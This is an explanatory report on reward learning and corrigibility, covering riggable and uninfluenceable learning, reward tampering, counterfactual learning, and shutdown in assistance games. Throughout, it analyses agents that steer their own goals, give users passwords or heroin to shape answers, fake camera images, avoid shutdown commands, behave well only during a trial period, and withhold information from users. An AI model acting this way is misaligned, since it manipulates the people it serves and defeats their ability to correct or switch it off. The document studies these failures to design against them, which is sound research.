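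The unriggable case is fragile, because the probability of ending up with banking is the same for both parents only if the two ways of disagreeing are equally likely. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example in which the agent finds one parent's diary before it asks. If the diary raises the chance of "banker" from the mother to 90% but leaves the father's at 50%, asking her has an expected value of 9.1, while asking him still has an expected value of 5.5. If the agent might come across such a diary, the process was riggable from the start, because the definition covers every partial history. When the parents agree, a diary doesn't make the process riggable, because anything the agent learns about one parent's answer applies equally to the other's.

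### A password bot

Giving an agent an extra ability can also make its learning process riggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe a bot that controls access to the secret part of an online forum. The bot gets a reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and a user has that right if they know the password. At first the bot only checks what users type. Its designers then let it send users a fixed message asking for the password. The process is still uninfluenceable, because the message doesn't affect who knows the password.

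Now the designers let the bot write its own messages. The bot does best by telling every user the password and then admitting them all. The reward and the rule for deciding who may enter have not changed, but the bot can now make it true that a user knows the password, whereas before it could only find out whether the user did.

Knowing the password worked well as a proxy for having permission until the bot could give the password away. The film assistant can similarly influence its viewer's taste. If it takes its goal from what she likes at the end of the year, serving her thrillers raises the expected probability that its goal will be to serve thrillers, so its learning process is riggable.

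This can be hard to see in a design. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* records a discussion with Rohin Shah, who pointed out that an assistance game has a true reward function by construction. An agent that plays the game optimally must treat that function as a fact, so it can't rig the learning relative to the game's prior. The reply was that this holds only when the agent is learning about something it can't influence. An agent that starts with even odds on cake and death, and updates on what its programmer tells it, can rig the process by influencing what the programmer says, even though it also appears to be learning in the ordinary Bayesian way.

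### Reversing a goal without changing the average

Even when a process is unriggable, the agent may be able to manipulate it. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, it will play white and get a reward of 1 if white wins. If the coin lands tails, it will play black and get a reward of 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, but not the side it plays for each result.

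The agent has an even chance of each reward function with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But the swap reverses the agent's goal, so that it tries to make its own side lose. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap.

Unriggability is too weak because it fixes the average reward function but not the circumstances in which each function applies. The swap lowers the probability that the agent should want white to win from 1 to 0 if the coin lands heads, and raises it from 0 to 1 if the coin lands tails, so the two changes cancel out. Armstrong had found the same gap in conservation of expected ethics. His stronger condition must hold given any fact, including how the coin lands, so it would rule out the swap.

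### When the two properties coincide

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Every unriggable process has the same average reward function, after every history, as some uninfluenceable process. The uninfluenceable process may need a different set of environments, but the agent's predictions about its observations stay the same. The expected value of every policy also stays the same, and so does the best policy.

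*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the result by imagining a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child decides to ask. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, the child has the same chances of hearing "banker" or "doctor" as when all four combinations of answers were equally likely. But there is now only one opinion to discover, and the child can't change it by choosing a parent.

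The proof in the paper constructs such a process algebraically, without a ghost. Write $R_B$ for the banker reward function and $R_D$ for the doctor one. When the parents disagree, the new process assigns an even mix of the two functions. When both favour banking, it assigns $\tfrac32R_B - \tfrac12R_D$, and when both favour medicine, it assigns the reverse. After the mother answers "banker", the father's answer is still equally likely to be either, so the average is

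$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32R_B - \tfrac12R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12R_B + \tfrac12R_D\right) = R_B,$$

as the original rule requires. But the new process gets there by using a reward function that counts success as a doctor against the child, which neither parent recommended.

Sometimes the construction also needs environments that can't exist. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then the child learns both answers. The child then knows exactly which world it is in, so averaging over worlds can't hide the influence of its choice. To make the theorem hold here, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets the same probability, and these impossible effects cancel out, so the child still makes the right predictions.

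In the chess example, too, the equivalent process has to include environments in which the agent's decision to swap changes how the coin lands. The theorem applies, but the agent still does best by swapping its goal and losing on purpose. So even an uninfluenceable process offers little protection if it is uninfluenceable only with respect to impossible environments. The property is reassuring only if the facts it depends on are real, such as an opinion the parents had settled on before the child asked.

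### Losing by every standard

A riggable process can make an agent choose something that is worse according to every reward function it is considering. In the case where the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", suppose that asking the mother costs 1 under both reward functions:

| Action | Banker reward function | Doctor reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | **9** | 0 |
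| Ask father | 10 | **1** |

Asking the father gives a higher number in both columns. But asking the mother selects the banker function, which gives 9, and asking the father selects the doctor function, which gives 1. The child can get only the bold numbers, so it accepts the penalty and asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues say that a policy sacrifices reward with certainty, relative to another policy, if every outcome it could lead to is worse than every outcome of the other according to every candidate reward function. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable learning process never does this.

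"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another, preserving averages and leaving unchanged which histories select which candidate. The penalty for asking the mother is one such relabelling, since it subtracts 1 from both functions whenever the child asks her.

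The proof constructs a relabelling for any riggable process. In such a process, two actions available at some point, $a$ and $b$, lead to different average reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues choose the new functions so that each gives exactly 1 more reward after $b$ than after $a$. The average function selected by $a$ gives 1 after $a$ and 2 after $b$, while the one selected by $b$ gives −1 after $a$ and 0 after $b$. The agent can get 1 by taking $a$ or 0 by taking $b$, so it takes $a$, although every candidate function gives more reward after $b$.

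Not every agent with a riggable learning process will waste reward. Without the penalty, for example, the child loses no reward by asking the mother. But the learning rule itself doesn't prevent the waste. Whether it happens depends on what the candidate functions reward, which designers can't easily check when they don't yet know what people want.

*Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives an earlier version of this argument. A reader suggested that the agent should choose each action using its current estimate of the reward function, and update the estimate only after seeing the result. This is current-reward-function optimisation applied to value learning. The child would no longer gain by choosing a convenient parent, and with the penalty in place, it would prefer to ask the father. But the agent that refused to ask about cake also chose its actions this way, so the suggestion can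 discourage learning. The reply was that the current estimate depends on what the agent has already done.

### What an uninfluenceable process still allows

Uninfluenceability concerns how an agent learns, not whether it learns the right thing. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI system that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it asks a guard at random and takes the answer as true, it is learning about a real feature of its environment, even though the guard may be the liar. The system can steer what it learns if it first investigates which guard is honest, which seems more sensible, and only has to accept an answer once it is sure of the guard. It can then stop investigating when it expects an answer that would be hard to act on, or use the time to force the honest guard to change his answer.

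Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it is running, because the agent can influence those people. The designers therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They can make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened under a fixed policy, but they then have to choose that policy and the original learning rule. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

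A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* raised a more basic objection. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that certainty, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. But it still has a strong incentive to drug the teacher. The reader concluded that a safety condition needs a causal model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

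The same objection applies to the film assistant. Its designers could fix its reward function in advance as the match between its picks and whatever the viewer likes that night. The assistant would then have nothing to learn about which reward function is correct, so it couldn't rig the learning, but it would still gain by turning the viewer into a fan of thrillers.

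## Tying the reward to something the agent cannot change

The film assistant would have no reason to change its viewer's taste if its reward depended on something its actions couldn't affect. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If the designers tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone put in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can find out what the function is but can't change it. If they tell it to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour's time, it can write the function itself. The designers can fix this by specifying the function that would have been in the envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put whatever it likes in the envelope, but what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

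Everitt and colleagues describe two algorithms that tie the reward to something the agent cannot change. Direct learning treats the intended reward function as a settled fact. Counterfactual learning bases the reward on what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed safe policy.

### Direct learning

A direct learner has no implemented reward function, at least in principle. It tries to maximise the intended function $\Theta_*$, which it can't see, and treats whatever the user provides as evidence about it. The designers supply a prior probability for each candidate function $\theta_*$. They also supply a likelihood, which gives the probability of each piece of evidence if that candidate is the intended one. The agent then chooses a policy as follows:

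1. For each policy it might follow, it simulates complete futures, including the evidence $d$ that the user would provide along the way.
2. For each simulated future, it applies Bayes' rule to all the evidence, past and simulated: $$P(\theta_* \mid s, d, a) \propto P(\theta_*)\,P(s, d \mid \theta_*, a).$$ Here $s$ and $a$ are the states and actions in that future.
3. It scores each state in that future by its expected reward under these updated probabilities.
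4. It averages the scores over the simulated futures and follows the policy with the highest average.

Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer could easily get the second step wrong by having the agent form its best guess from the evidence so far and use that guess to score the future. This would produce a TI-ignoring agent, which plans as if it will never learn anything more.

In the diagram for direct learning, every path from the user's evidence to a reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore gain from influencing the evidence only by making it more informative. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, add that the agent can't gain by steering the evidence, because a Bayesian agent can't plan to move its beliefs in a chosen direction. For example, if the agent arranges to hear "thrillers",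 it learns nothing from that answer.

The result requires versions of the assumptions behind current-reward-function optimisation, including privacy. Privacy fails if, for example, the viewer's ratings also decide which films her local cinema shows, because the assistant then has another reason to influence her ratings.

### Counterfactual learning

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a safe policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and keep their original learning rule $\rho$. In an environment $\mu$, the probability that $R$ is the correct reward function is then

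$$P(R \mid \eta, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi^{\text{safe}}, \mu)\,P(R \mid h_n, \rho).$$

The sum runs over the complete histories that the safe policy could produce, and the old rule uses each history to assign probabilities to reward functions. The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in the formula.

Everitt and colleagues' version works in four steps:

1. The agent simulates a future under the policy it is considering, including any updates the user would make to its reward function.
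2. It uses that future, together with the past, to infer what the user wants.
3. It predicts which reward functions the user would have installed if the agent had followed the safe policy from the start.
4. It scores the states in the simulated future with those counterfactual functions, and picks the policy with the best average score.

In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user's tile as soon as it can, because it needs the user's correction to find out what to gather. A counterfactual learner may not need to go. If its safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there, and it has already explored enough to know how the user makes corrections, it can work out that the user would have told it to gather diamonds had it followed that policy, and start gathering them.

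### The career gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested counterfactual learning in a gridworld version of the child's choice between banking and medicine. The board is four squares wide and three high. The father is one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother is two squares east. Money is just north of the start and a stethoscope is just south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

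The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it visits. Until then, its reward function is an even mix of the two. The counterfactual agent's safe policy is to go east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into the wall. So the agent maximises whatever the mother would recommend. Armstrong and colleagues trained both agents by Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup, and treated the mother's answer as correct when scoring them.

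In one setup, the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor". The counterfactual agent goes straight north to the money and gets 9.9. The standard agent visits the mother first and then comes back for the money, which takes five moves, so it gets 9.5. It already knows what she will say, but it can't count the full value of the money until she says it. Going straight north would have been better under both reward functions.

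In another setup, both parents always say "doctor". The counterfactual agent goes south and gets 0.9. The standard agent goes north to avoid both parents, because either would leave it with the doctor function and its small reward. Under its even mix of reward functions, the money is worth 5, so it expects $5 - 0.1 = 4.9$, but under the doctor function, which both parents would have recommended, it gets $-0.1$.

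The agents also differ when all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. The round trip takes three moves, so the agent estimates its reward as 9.7 or 0.7, depending on his answer, with an average of 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then it collects the wrong object and its true reward is $-0.3$. Its true average is therefore 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and averages 5.0.

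If the parents always agree, it doesn't matter which one the agent asks. Both agents then ask the father and average 5.2.

The scoring favours the counterfactual agent, because that agent's own learning rule defines the right answer. But the standard agent's trip in the first setup is pointless regardless of this bias, because it loses reward by either parent's standard.

### An agent that never asks

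Current-reward-function optimisation also removes the agent's motive to steer learning. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test it in this gridworld, so the figures for it are this report's own calculations.

Suppose the agent ignores future changes to its objective. It starts with the even mix, under which the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5. After the penalty for one move, going north is worth 4.9 and going south 0.4. Visiting a parent would only add to the penalty, because the agent plans as if the parent's answer won't change its objective. So it goes straight north in every setup.

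If the mother always says "banker", it gets 9.9, as much as the counterfactual agent. If both parents always say "doctor", it gets $-0.1$, just like the standard agent that refused to ask. If all four combinations are equally likely, the mother recommends banking half the time, so its true average is

$$\tfrac12(9.9) + \tfrac12(-0.1) = 4.9.$$

The same calculation applies when the parents always agree.

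| Parents' answers | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent | Agent that ignores future changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The 4.9 in the third row is twice the standard agent's average and only 0.1 below the counterfactual agent's. That 0.1 gap is small mostly because the stethoscope is worth so little. Asking the mother lets the agent collect the stethoscope when that is the right choice, which adds 0.5 on average, but the extra moves subtract 0.4. If the stethoscope were also worth 10, the counterfactual agent would average 9.5 and the agent that never asks would still average 4.9.

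Removing the motive to steer learning therefore doesn't create a motive to learn. Everitt and Hutter reach the same conclusion about agents that judge the future by their current reward model. In their example, an agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its reward model hasn't learned this yet. The agent will probably steal anyway and stop only when people correct it. An agent that took the future correction into account might never steal.

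Uninfluenceable learners can take such corrections into account. Everitt and colleagues add that a learner unsure of what it will learn may plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make it more careful about side effects.

### When the model of the person is wrong

A direct learner depends heavily on its likelihood, the designers' model of how people give evidence. It can't learn this model from experience, because it never observes the intended reward function and so can't check how well the evidence matches it. Designers often assume that people act roughly rationally in pursuit of what they want, but this doesn't describe evidence the agent has tampered with. If the agent can falsify a rating and its model doesn't account for false ratings, it will treat the falsified rating as genuine.

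Everitt and colleagues say that counterfactual learning avoids this problem. The agent has to predict what the user would have done under the safe policy, and it can learn to do so if people respond to events the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. Their algorithm still uses Bayes' rule to infer what the user wants, but only as a step towards predicting the user's updates. The agent can compare such predictions with updates it has seen.

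Errors in a direct learner can also make it ignore orders. Assistance games are a form of direct learning. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses one to argue that a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 1 or $-1$. Acting immediately is worth 0 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a rational person will allow the action only when it is worth 1, so waiting is worth 0.5 on average.

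In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two reasons why the robot might not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a system's incentive to defer. The system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or $-50$. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system calculates the risky action's value as $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. The risky action then looks better whatever $\theta$ is. The system is still uncertain about $\theta$, but nothing it could learn about $\theta$ would change its choice.

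In 5% of games, the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1. The person loses 50 in each of these games, which lowers their average by 2.5. Since they never gain more than 2 in a game, they can't make the average positive whatever instructions they give.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. If the designers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and shut the system down if it does something else, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty system will take a route on which the command isn't available if it can.

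Carey tries two ways of adjusting the reward to prevent this. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working system shut down, so the system achieves nothing. The designers could instead make the shutdown reward exactly equal to what the system would expect from carrying on. It then accepts shutdown if avoiding the command would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the command for even a trivial benefit, such as spare parts from the shutdown button.

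He also examines a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). The system follows the person's orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it obeys from then on. Carey imagines a system that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good action and the system's predictions look perfect, but when the trial period ends, it starts doing the bad one.

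### Replies to Carey

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* extends Carey's criticism to systems without programming errors. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth $-1$ and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. Shutting down would be best if the game had only one round, but with 99 rounds left, the robot does better to stay on and propose the other action. The problem disappears if the person can also say "wait", because "shut down" then means that no other action is worth trying. A robot may also override a person who makes enough mistakes, or act without asking because asking takes up the person's time.

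One commenter on that post replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, and that the researchers who proposed assistance games never claimed to have solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. He would also prefer an assistant that asks only when it is unsure to one that asks before every small action. But he concedes that a confident system with a bad model is a problem. If it is convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream and she asks for chocolate, it may decide that she is reluctant to admit she prefers vanilla.

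The suggested remedies keep the system uncertain about how people behave as well as what they want, for example by including many models of human behaviour. This should help in the ice cream case if, in one of the models, she means what she says. It wouldn't help with Carey's sign error, because that system includes no alternative with a different sign. Carey argues that a system would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

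*Human Control* (2023) lists four conditions that together guarantee that an assistance agent shuts down when it should:

- The agent can work out the person's values with certainty from what it observes.
- The agent controls whether it shuts down.
- The person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown.
- The agent knows everything the person has observed.

An agent that meets the first condition has already learned the right values, so the guarantee is least useful when an agent has learned the wrong ones, which is when people most need an off switch.

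Carey instead recommends a small shutdown module whose code the designers can verify. The module should work even if the rest of the system contains serious errors, and the system should have no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game, but leaves the design to others.

### Ignored corrections

Both kinds of uninfluenceable learner may disregard a real correction. A direct learner won't change course if it judges the correction uninformative, which is useful if the user is mistaken but not if the agent has misjudged the user. A counterfactual learner may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy. Suppose the film assistant's safe policy is to recommend nothing, and the viewer complains about last night's film. She would have had nothing to complain about under the safe policy, so her complaint affects the assistant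 only if it changes the assistant's estimate of what she would have said under that policy.

Everitt and colleagues propose combining this kind of learning with current-reward-function optimisation. The agent is TI-ignoring about changes to its learning process, so it can still anticipate learning from the user but has no incentive to protect that process. If the process starts causing problems, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current reward function.

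Some arrangement like this is needed anyway, because an uninfluenceable learning process is still a program that the agent might rewrite. But this agent, like any TI-ignoring agent, has no reason to help with the repair, so the user has to notice the problem and be able to reach the agent.

### Learning by force

Neither method removes the agent's incentive to get information. Everitt and colleagues consider this incentive mostly desirable, but point out that an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn the user's preferences sooner. The interrogation wouldn't change which reward function is correct, so uninfluenceability doesn't rule it out.

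Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that an assistant may have a reason to withhold information from a person even if it shares all the person's goals. An assistant interferes with observation when it chooses an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One reason to do this is to find out what the person wants. For example, a film assistant might hide the reviews from a viewer who always picks the best-reviewed film, so that her choice shows which genre she likes.

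This motive disappears if the person can tell the assistant her preferences or if she plays the game optimally, though optimal play may require her to signal her preferences through an unnatural code. The interference isn't necessarily harmful, because the assistant weighs what she loses now against how much better it can serve her later. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can still form accurate probabilities about the world, though she will be less certain.

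The same weighing would discourage an interrogation if the agent's candidate reward functions penalize the user's distress. If the designers left distress out of all of them, the agent would lose little reward by interrogating the user to learn the goal. An uninfluenceable process would then have kept the agent from choosing its own goal, but would not have kept it from mistreating the user to learn that goal.

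### Choosing the safe policy

A counterfactual learner can only be as well informed as it would have been under its safe policy. Everitt and colleagues want that policy to have as little influence on the user as possible. Everitt and Hutter worry that the policy may not produce relevant evidence, since the agent can't redirect it towards a question that turns out to matter. They suggest a policy that seeks knowledge, or one that acts at random.

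These aims can conflict. In the career gridworld, a safe policy that never visited a parent would influence neither of them, but the counterfactual agent would be left with the even mix and would go north in every setup, as the agent that never asks does. If the safe policy went to the father, his answer would count as correct, and the standard agent's choice to ask him in the third setup would no longer be a mistake. The method gives the designers no basis for choosing between the parents.

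For the film assistant, a safe policy of recommending nothing would leave the viewer's taste unchanged but reveal little about it. A year of random recommendations would reveal more, but might also change what she likes.

Direct learning doesn't need a safe policy, but it does need a fact that the agent can't change. Recent work on assistance games still assumes such a fact. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to differ from one round to the next, but fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The assistant can follow a viewer whose taste shifts from silent films to thrillers, as long as its own recommendations don't influence the shift.

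## Whether one causal analysis covers both failures

The child who picks which parent to ask and the agent that steps on a parameter tile both choose the reward function they will be scored on. Stuart Armstrong, who helped define riggable and uninfluenceable learning, calls rigging a form of wireheading that value learners are particularly prone to. On his account, rigging happens when a causal arrow runs from the agent to whatever it is learning about. The password bot's designers created such an arrow when they let it write its own messages.

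If the two failures are the same, it should be possible to restate a tampering problem as a learning problem. Armstrong (2020) does this variable by variable in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*.

### The translation

Armstrong combines the two formalisms by defining the learning process $\rho$ and the reward functions on partial histories as well as complete ones, so there is a reward at every step. He then splits each observation into a state $S_j$, which the reward function scores, and data $D_j$, which indicate the reward function to use. In the career gridworld, a parent's answer is data, and the agent's position relative to the money is part of the state.

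The remaining pieces then correspond as follows:

| Learning formalism | Tampering formalism |
|---|---|
| Learning process $\rho$ | Rule for inferring a reward function from the data |
| Environment $\mu$ | Environment together with the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ |
| For an uninfluenceable process: $\mu$ together with $\eta$, the rule that reads a reward function off the environment | Environment together with $\Theta_*$ |

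The intended reward function counts as part of the environment, like other unknown facts about the world, because the agent can't see it and learns about it only through the data.

Armstrong notes that the last row matches the pairs as wholes, not member by member. His $\mu$ contains more than the environment in the tampering formalism, and $\eta$ contains less than $\Theta_*$. For example, if the child's parents agree on a career, $\mu$ already includes their opinion, and $\eta$ only has to be the rule "adopt it". In the tampering formalism, $\Theta_*$ would be the opinion itself.

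In Armstrong's diagram, the inferred reward function depends on the data alone. The direct learner described by Everitt and colleagues also considers its own actions when it interprets the data, so it can discount an answer it extracted by force. The translation can allow for this because $\rho$ may depend on the whole history.

### Rocks and diamonds as a learning problem

Applying the translation to the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld is this report's own exercise, and so are the two counterexamples that follow it.

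Let the data be the readings of the two parameter tiles, and let the state be the positions of the rocks and diamonds. The learning process is "whatever the tiles say". Write $x$ for the number of diamonds in the goal area and $y$ for the number of rocks. The agent's first move then determines what it learns:

| First move | Diamond tile, rock tile | Reward function learned | Reward for one diamond and one rock |
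|---|---|---|---|
| Keep off all three tiles | −1, +1 | $y - x$ | 0 |
| Step on the diamond tile | +1, +1 | $x + y$ | 2 |
| Step on the rock tile | −1, −1 | $-x - y$ | −2 |
| Visit the user | +1, −1 | $x - y$ | 0 |

Each move leads with certainty to a different reward function, so the expected reward function depends on the policy, and the process is riggable. The agent values a policy by the total reward it expects to observe, which is also what a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises, so in this case tampering is the same thing as rigging.

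But visiting the user also changes the learned reward function. Riggability is a property of the learning rule, and it doesn't distinguish an agent that accepts a correction from one that toggles a tile. Everitt and colleagues can distinguish them because their designers list the intended conditions. Armstrong's translation has no such list, so it preserves the mechanism of the influence without the judgement that some influence is improper.

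A remedy from value learning does carry over. The designers could treat the user's wishes as hidden and the tile readings as evidence of them. An agent that toggled a tile itself would then learn nothing about those wishes from the new reading.

### Faking images without rigging anything

In the version of the gridworld with a camera, the reward function is fixed and counts the diamonds in the image. The corresponding learning process gives probability 1 to that function after every history. To show that this process is uninfluenceable, let $\eta$ give probability 1 to the same function in every environment. Averaging over environments then gives 1 whatever the agent has done, as the definition requires.

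The agent sees four tiles at a time, and it can still cover all four by sticking pictures of diamonds on its lens, although the board has only one real diamond. None of the theorems about unriggable or uninfluenceable learning rules this out. They also don't rule out an agent that is certain its reward measures its teacher's smiles.

The translation misses this failure because it assumes that the reward function scores the state. Here it scores an image, and the agent interferes with the relation between the image and the state. The agent is supposed to change the number of diamonds in the goal area, so we can't repair the match by treating that number as what the agent is "learning" and the pictures as a way to rig that learning. A rule against influencing the number would also forbid pushing a diamond into the goal area.

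### Rigging nothing on average

In the chess example, the agent can swap its two reward functions before a coin toss. This process is unriggable, but its causal influence diagram still has a path from the decision to swap, through the learned reward function, to the reward. Such a path therefore doesn't imply that a process is riggable.

A path shows only that an incentive is possible, but an example shows that this one can exist. Suppose there are no draws, the agent wins at most half its games however well it plays, and it can always lose on purpose. Without the swap, its expected reward is at most 0.5. With the swap, it can get a reward of 1 by losing, so every optimal policy swaps. If the agent keeps an optimal policy but has the reward function it would have had without the swap, it gets a reward only when its own side wins. That happens at most half the time, so its expected reward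 falls from 1 to 0.5 or less. This drop meets the condition for an instrumental control incentive, so the agent has an incentive to control its reward function even though the process is unriggable.

In a reply to Armstrong, Ryan Carey guessed that unriggability is like a zero average treatment effect of the agent's decision on the reward function, while uninfluenceability is like a zero effect in every individual case. In a drug trial, the individual treatment effect is the difference the drug makes to one patient, and the average treatment effect is the mean of those differences. A drug that helps half the patients and harms the other half equally has an average effect of zero. Similarly, the swap reverses the agent's goal whichever way the coin lands, and the two reversals cancel out on average.

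The guess works only if it refers to the correct reward function, not the agent's estimate of it. When the parents agree, asking one of them moves the child's estimate all the way from an even mix to certainty, but the process is uninfluenceable because asking doesn't change which reward function is correct.

Carey's comparison may also explain why every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent. A trial can't reveal individual effects directly, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Likewise, the agent's predictions about its observations determine the averages but not what would have happened in each world under another action. A theorist can therefore choose a set of worlds in which the individual effects are zero.

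The chess process becomes riggable if the agent can get extra information, as does the child's process in the diary example from *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. Suppose the agent learns, before deciding whether to make the swap, that the coin has a 90% chance of landing heads. Its chance of ending up with the function that rewards a win for white is then 90% without the swap and 10% with it. Designers who tested for riggability could catch the problem by including such information in the test.

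| How the reward is set | What the agent can change to get more | Riggable | Influenceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the parameter tiles | The reward function | Yes | Yes |
| By a coin, with a swap allowed | The reward function | No | Yes |
| Fixed: diamonds in the image | The image | No | No |
| Fixed: real diamonds | The positions of the diamonds | No | No |

The causal diagram covers tampering with the reward function, tampering with the inputs and manipulating the learning, but it also covers honest work, because all four have a path from action to reward. The last two rows have the same entries under both tests from the learning formalism and differ only in which path the designers want the agent to use.

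### A rigged learner or a badly chosen reward

There is a more basic doubt about whether corrupted learning is a failure of its own. For any learning process, Armstrong and colleagues define a single combined reward function:

$$R^\rho(h_n) = \sum_R P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\,R(h_n).$$

The reward function $R^\rho$ gives each history the reward that the learning process would end up assigning to it. An agent that learned nothing about its goal and maximised $R^\rho$ would follow the same policy as the learner.

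For the child who knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", $R^\rho$ is 10 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. A child rigging its choice of career could have these rewards, but so could a child who likes talking to its mother. Armstrong and colleagues accept that nobody can tell from $R^\rho$ whether the learning process was riggable, so they ask whether a learning process is bad rather than whether the agent's reward function or behaviour is.

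Perhaps a rigged learner is just an agent with a badly chosen fixed reward. Armstrong discussed this with Rohin Shah in 2020, beginning in the comments on *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*. Shah described a system with an estimator, which applies a fixed rule to a person's behavior to infer what they want, and an actor, which tries to score well by that estimate. He agreed that the actor would rig the estimator. For example, the actor might give the person heroin, because they would then ask for more and the estimator would infer that they like it.

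Shah proposes building a single system that does both jobs and follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior, as in an assistance game. Such a system could still go badly wrong. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, misread the result and keep giving it to them. But it would not give them heroin to make them ask for it.

Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a single system can reach the same outcome without one part of it tricking the other. Suppose the system has worked out that a person would refuse heroin if asked now, but would say yes after being given some. If it also assumes that people know what they want and say so, it needs a reward function that explains both answers. One candidate makes heroin bad if the system asks first and good if the system gives it before asking.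 Once the system finds this function plausible, its best policy is to give the heroin first.

### How the heroin case depends on the model

The disagreement is older than this exchange. Armstrong (2016) argued in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that a machine in an assistance game could force a person to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. The researcher Jessica Taylor replied with an example in which the machine assigns a 40% chance that the person likes heroin, which would make giving it worth 5, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, which would make giving it worth −5. The machine also assigns an 80% chance that the person will report their preference correctly, whether or not they have had heroin.

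Giving heroin straight away is worth

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-5) = -1.$$

If the machine asks first and gives heroin only after a "yes", it expects

$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 \times (-5) = 1,$$

so it asks. It has no reason to use heroin to get a "yes", because it believes that the drug has no effect on the answer. It expects a "yes" 44% of the time either way.

Armstrong replied that his machine can predict what heroin does. Taylor's model predicts badly if nearly everyone who has been given heroin says yes, and she asked whether he expected the machine to replace that model. If the replacement treats answers given under the influence of heroin as unreliable, the machine learns little from them and gains nothing by producing them. If the replacement still treats every answer as correct, the machine has to attribute the pattern to a preference that depends on being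 given heroin first.

Paul Christiano argued in the same discussion that rigging requires one of two design choices. Either the designers specify directly how the machine should update on what it observes, instead of giving it a model of how preferences cause behaviour, or their model treats the machine's actions as a cause of the person's preferences. He didn't think designers would do either. In an ordinary Bayesian model, he reasoned, a machine is misled by a forced answer only if it overlooks its own influence on that answer, in which case it has no reason to exert that influence.

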